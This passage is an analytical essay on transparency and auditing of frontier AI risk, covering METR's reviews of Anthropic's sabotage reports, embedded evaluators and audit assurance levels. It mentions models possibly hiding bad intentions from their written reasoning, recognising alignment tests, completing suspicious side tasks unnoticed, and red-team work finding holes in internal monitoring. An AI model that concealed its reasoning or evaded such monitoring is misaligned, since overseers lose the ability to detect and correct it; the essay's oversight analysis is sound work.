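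Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, suggest starting from the decisions that readers have to make. They borrow a test from financial reporting, where information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the main readers' decisions. A benchmark score may be material to an AI researcher and mean little to an investor, who would rather know which director is responsible for the risk. (Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which has drafted disclosure recommendations of its own, and Allison-Hope has it as a client.)

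Under this test, a risk evaluation needs a short public account of the decision and a longer one for specialists. A developer also can't defend a redaction just by showing that most people wouldn't understand the missing passage.

### Publishing evidence or auditing claims

Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the current enthusiasm for verification is premature, because nobody has settled how to measure the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Cotra works at METR but writes for herself. She writes that companies publish alignment scores, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. She adds that most of the companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

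Cotra expects the industry will eventually need shared, enforced standards. People can't write them until they know what companies are doing now and how well it works. She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and to publish as much of it as possible.

She sees three benefits. Competitors could copy each other's safety methods, which they mostly learn about from public documents because private exchanges are legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a disaster but gain less from fast development, could join the debate. Readers could also tell whether an evaluator was rigorous or just friendly to the developer.

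Her example is METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says METR documented the attack with Redwood Research, another non-profit. METR published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Even so, Cotra believes that a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. Few system cards would meet that standard.

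Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put more weight on confidential access. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of AI companies. He and his co-authors argue that publication alone can't create justified trust, because many of the relevant details are properly secret and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to examine those details, check the company's claims, and publish conclusions others can rely on. The audits would cover the whole company, including its security and internal use of models.

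They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
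| AAL-3 | A similarly broad picture, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

An audit at either level available today could therefore miss a determined deception. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true, much as a good risk evaluation record has a review date.

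Cotra accepts that some evidence has to stay secret, and Brundage and colleagues want published reports to include the auditors' reasoning. Both want evaluators to choose their own questions and someone to check the evaluators. Cotra would leave that checking to other scientists, while Brundage and colleagues propose a supervisory body modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. Several METR employees are among Brundage's co-authors, so the two proposals don't come from opposing groups.

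They differ on what the reader should receive, and the better answer depends on the claim. An auditor can rerun the tests behind "our filters miss 3% of attack requests". Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous, coherent goals is harder to audit because, as METR found, Anthropic never specified how much or what kind of misbehaviour would count against it. Publishing the observations is more useful for a claim like that. But where the decisive evidence is secret, as METR says much of it was in Anthropic's August report, readers have to trust somebody who has seen it.

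### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's first three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how far an outsider with confidential access can get.

| Review | What METR saw | Main criticism | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, an internal review, sample test data, written answers and one employee interview | The models might reason about bad aims without showing it | Serious issues fell from 6 to 3, and minor ones from 17 to 9 |
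| March 2026, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Alignment tests that the model may have recognised, and little evidence about the limits of its abilities | Revisions removed 2 serious and 6 minor issues |
| May 2026, automated research | Survey questions, monitoring results and an internal review | Evidence too weak to support the conclusion | METR expected a correction to the survey result |

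METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, but increasingly for its own reasons. In March, METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model. In May, METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. A headline such as "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would leave out these qualifications.

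METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the most useful exchange, which took place during the first review. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One concerned training pressure on the model's written reasoning, which matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic's staff had missed the error, and nobody could have found it by reading the original version.

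The May review concerned a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic got this result. Five employees had first given more worrying answers, and Anthropic contacted them for clarification. Four then said the chance was below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted this as a no.

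The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The published result would have looked the same if all 15 people who chose it had put the chance at 40%. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", asking more people and using more neutral wording. The survey's title told employees it was about a particular safety level, and one table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". Publishing the questionnaire would have let anyone make these criticisms without exposing any secret that METR mentions.

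Outside reviewers also learn things that never reach the public report. Anthropic told METR privately that one experiment on Opus 4.6 had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

### Embedded evaluators

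On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Reuters had reported that both companies sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, but Anthropic became more flexible as talks continued.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about model design because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but will generally try to share such details when the need is great enough.

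Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | A narrowly defined investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can publicly dispute the redactions |
| Third, used by METR | Similar to an employee's | Much as in the second tier |

Removing the veto is an improvement. In the spring, Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing its reviews at all, and METR said then that it wanted to limit such control to redactions. The change did not apply to every review immediately, since the one METR published on 20 October still disclosed a veto.

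OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise, because each group gets only the access its assessment needs. Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether models could work against their developers undetected, and will publish two reports.

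Apollo's terms with OpenAI also cover what employees say in conversation, which redaction marks don't address. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

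Employees also have to feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, private interviews would be less informative, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

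### Dependence on the developer

Evaluators depend on the developer for access, and the developer can decline to invite a harsh one back. Being paid by the developer creates a second dependence. According to Clubic, Anthropic expects its evaluators to have no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Other evaluators published an open letter arguing against significant commercial ties of this kind.

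Independent funding removes one of these pressures. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably afford to lose a client more easily than a consultancy, but it still needs the companies' permission to see anything. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. They also want alternatives to companies paying for their own audits.

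Independent reviewers may lack the capacity to audit a laboratory. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend much of their time keeping up with its documents. Access also can't make up for weak tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure results are informative about settings other than the ones tested.

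### Objections to more documentation

Keeping good records takes up the time of the people best able to find dangers. If the file on Model H took its testers three weeks, they could have spent those weeks on the extra elicitation the model needed. That is a good reason to keep records short but a weaker reason to keep none, because a team that doesn't write down its elicitation effort is less likely to notice that more is needed.

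Review adds delay. METR's first three reviews took between four and ten weeks from their official start to publication, and all of them appeared after Anthropic had released the models they covered. Waiting for such reviews would delay useful models for people, including those who defend computer systems, but a review that arrives after release can improve only the next decision. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by starting during training, which is perhaps the best practical argument for them.

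A longer report can also make its argument harder to find. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists among its topics an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic disclosed this in section 5.2.5 of its own report, and few people read that far. Cutting the section would have made the report easier to read but less honest. A better remedy is to state the decision and the evidence that could overturn it on the first page. In its first review, METR similarly asked Anthropic to identify which evidence was critical to its conclusion.

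The objection about compliance is harder to answer. Once documents are scored against a checklist, companies learn to write for the checklist, and staff who expect publication may phrase their doubts more carefully or withhold them. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. Allison-Hope and Wallace, who spent decades on sustainability reporting, observe that companies often describe their programmes and practices when readers would learn more from a description of the real risks. Keeping a separate internal version helps staff write candidly, provided that a reviewer can compare it with the public one.

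These drawbacks would be easier to accept if there were strong evidence that disclosure makes companies behave better, but so far there are only individual cases, with no comparison group. Anthropic corrected its account of training pressure because METR asked about it, and METR noted that the company had also suggested steps to avoid such pressure in future models. Outside testers have also found problems that companies could then fix. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, also found some.

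Most of these cases involved confidential access, so they are stronger evidence for outside review than for publication. They also mainly concern reports and monitoring systems. METR's first three reviews describe many revisions to Anthropic's documents, but no release that the company delayed or restricted because of a review.
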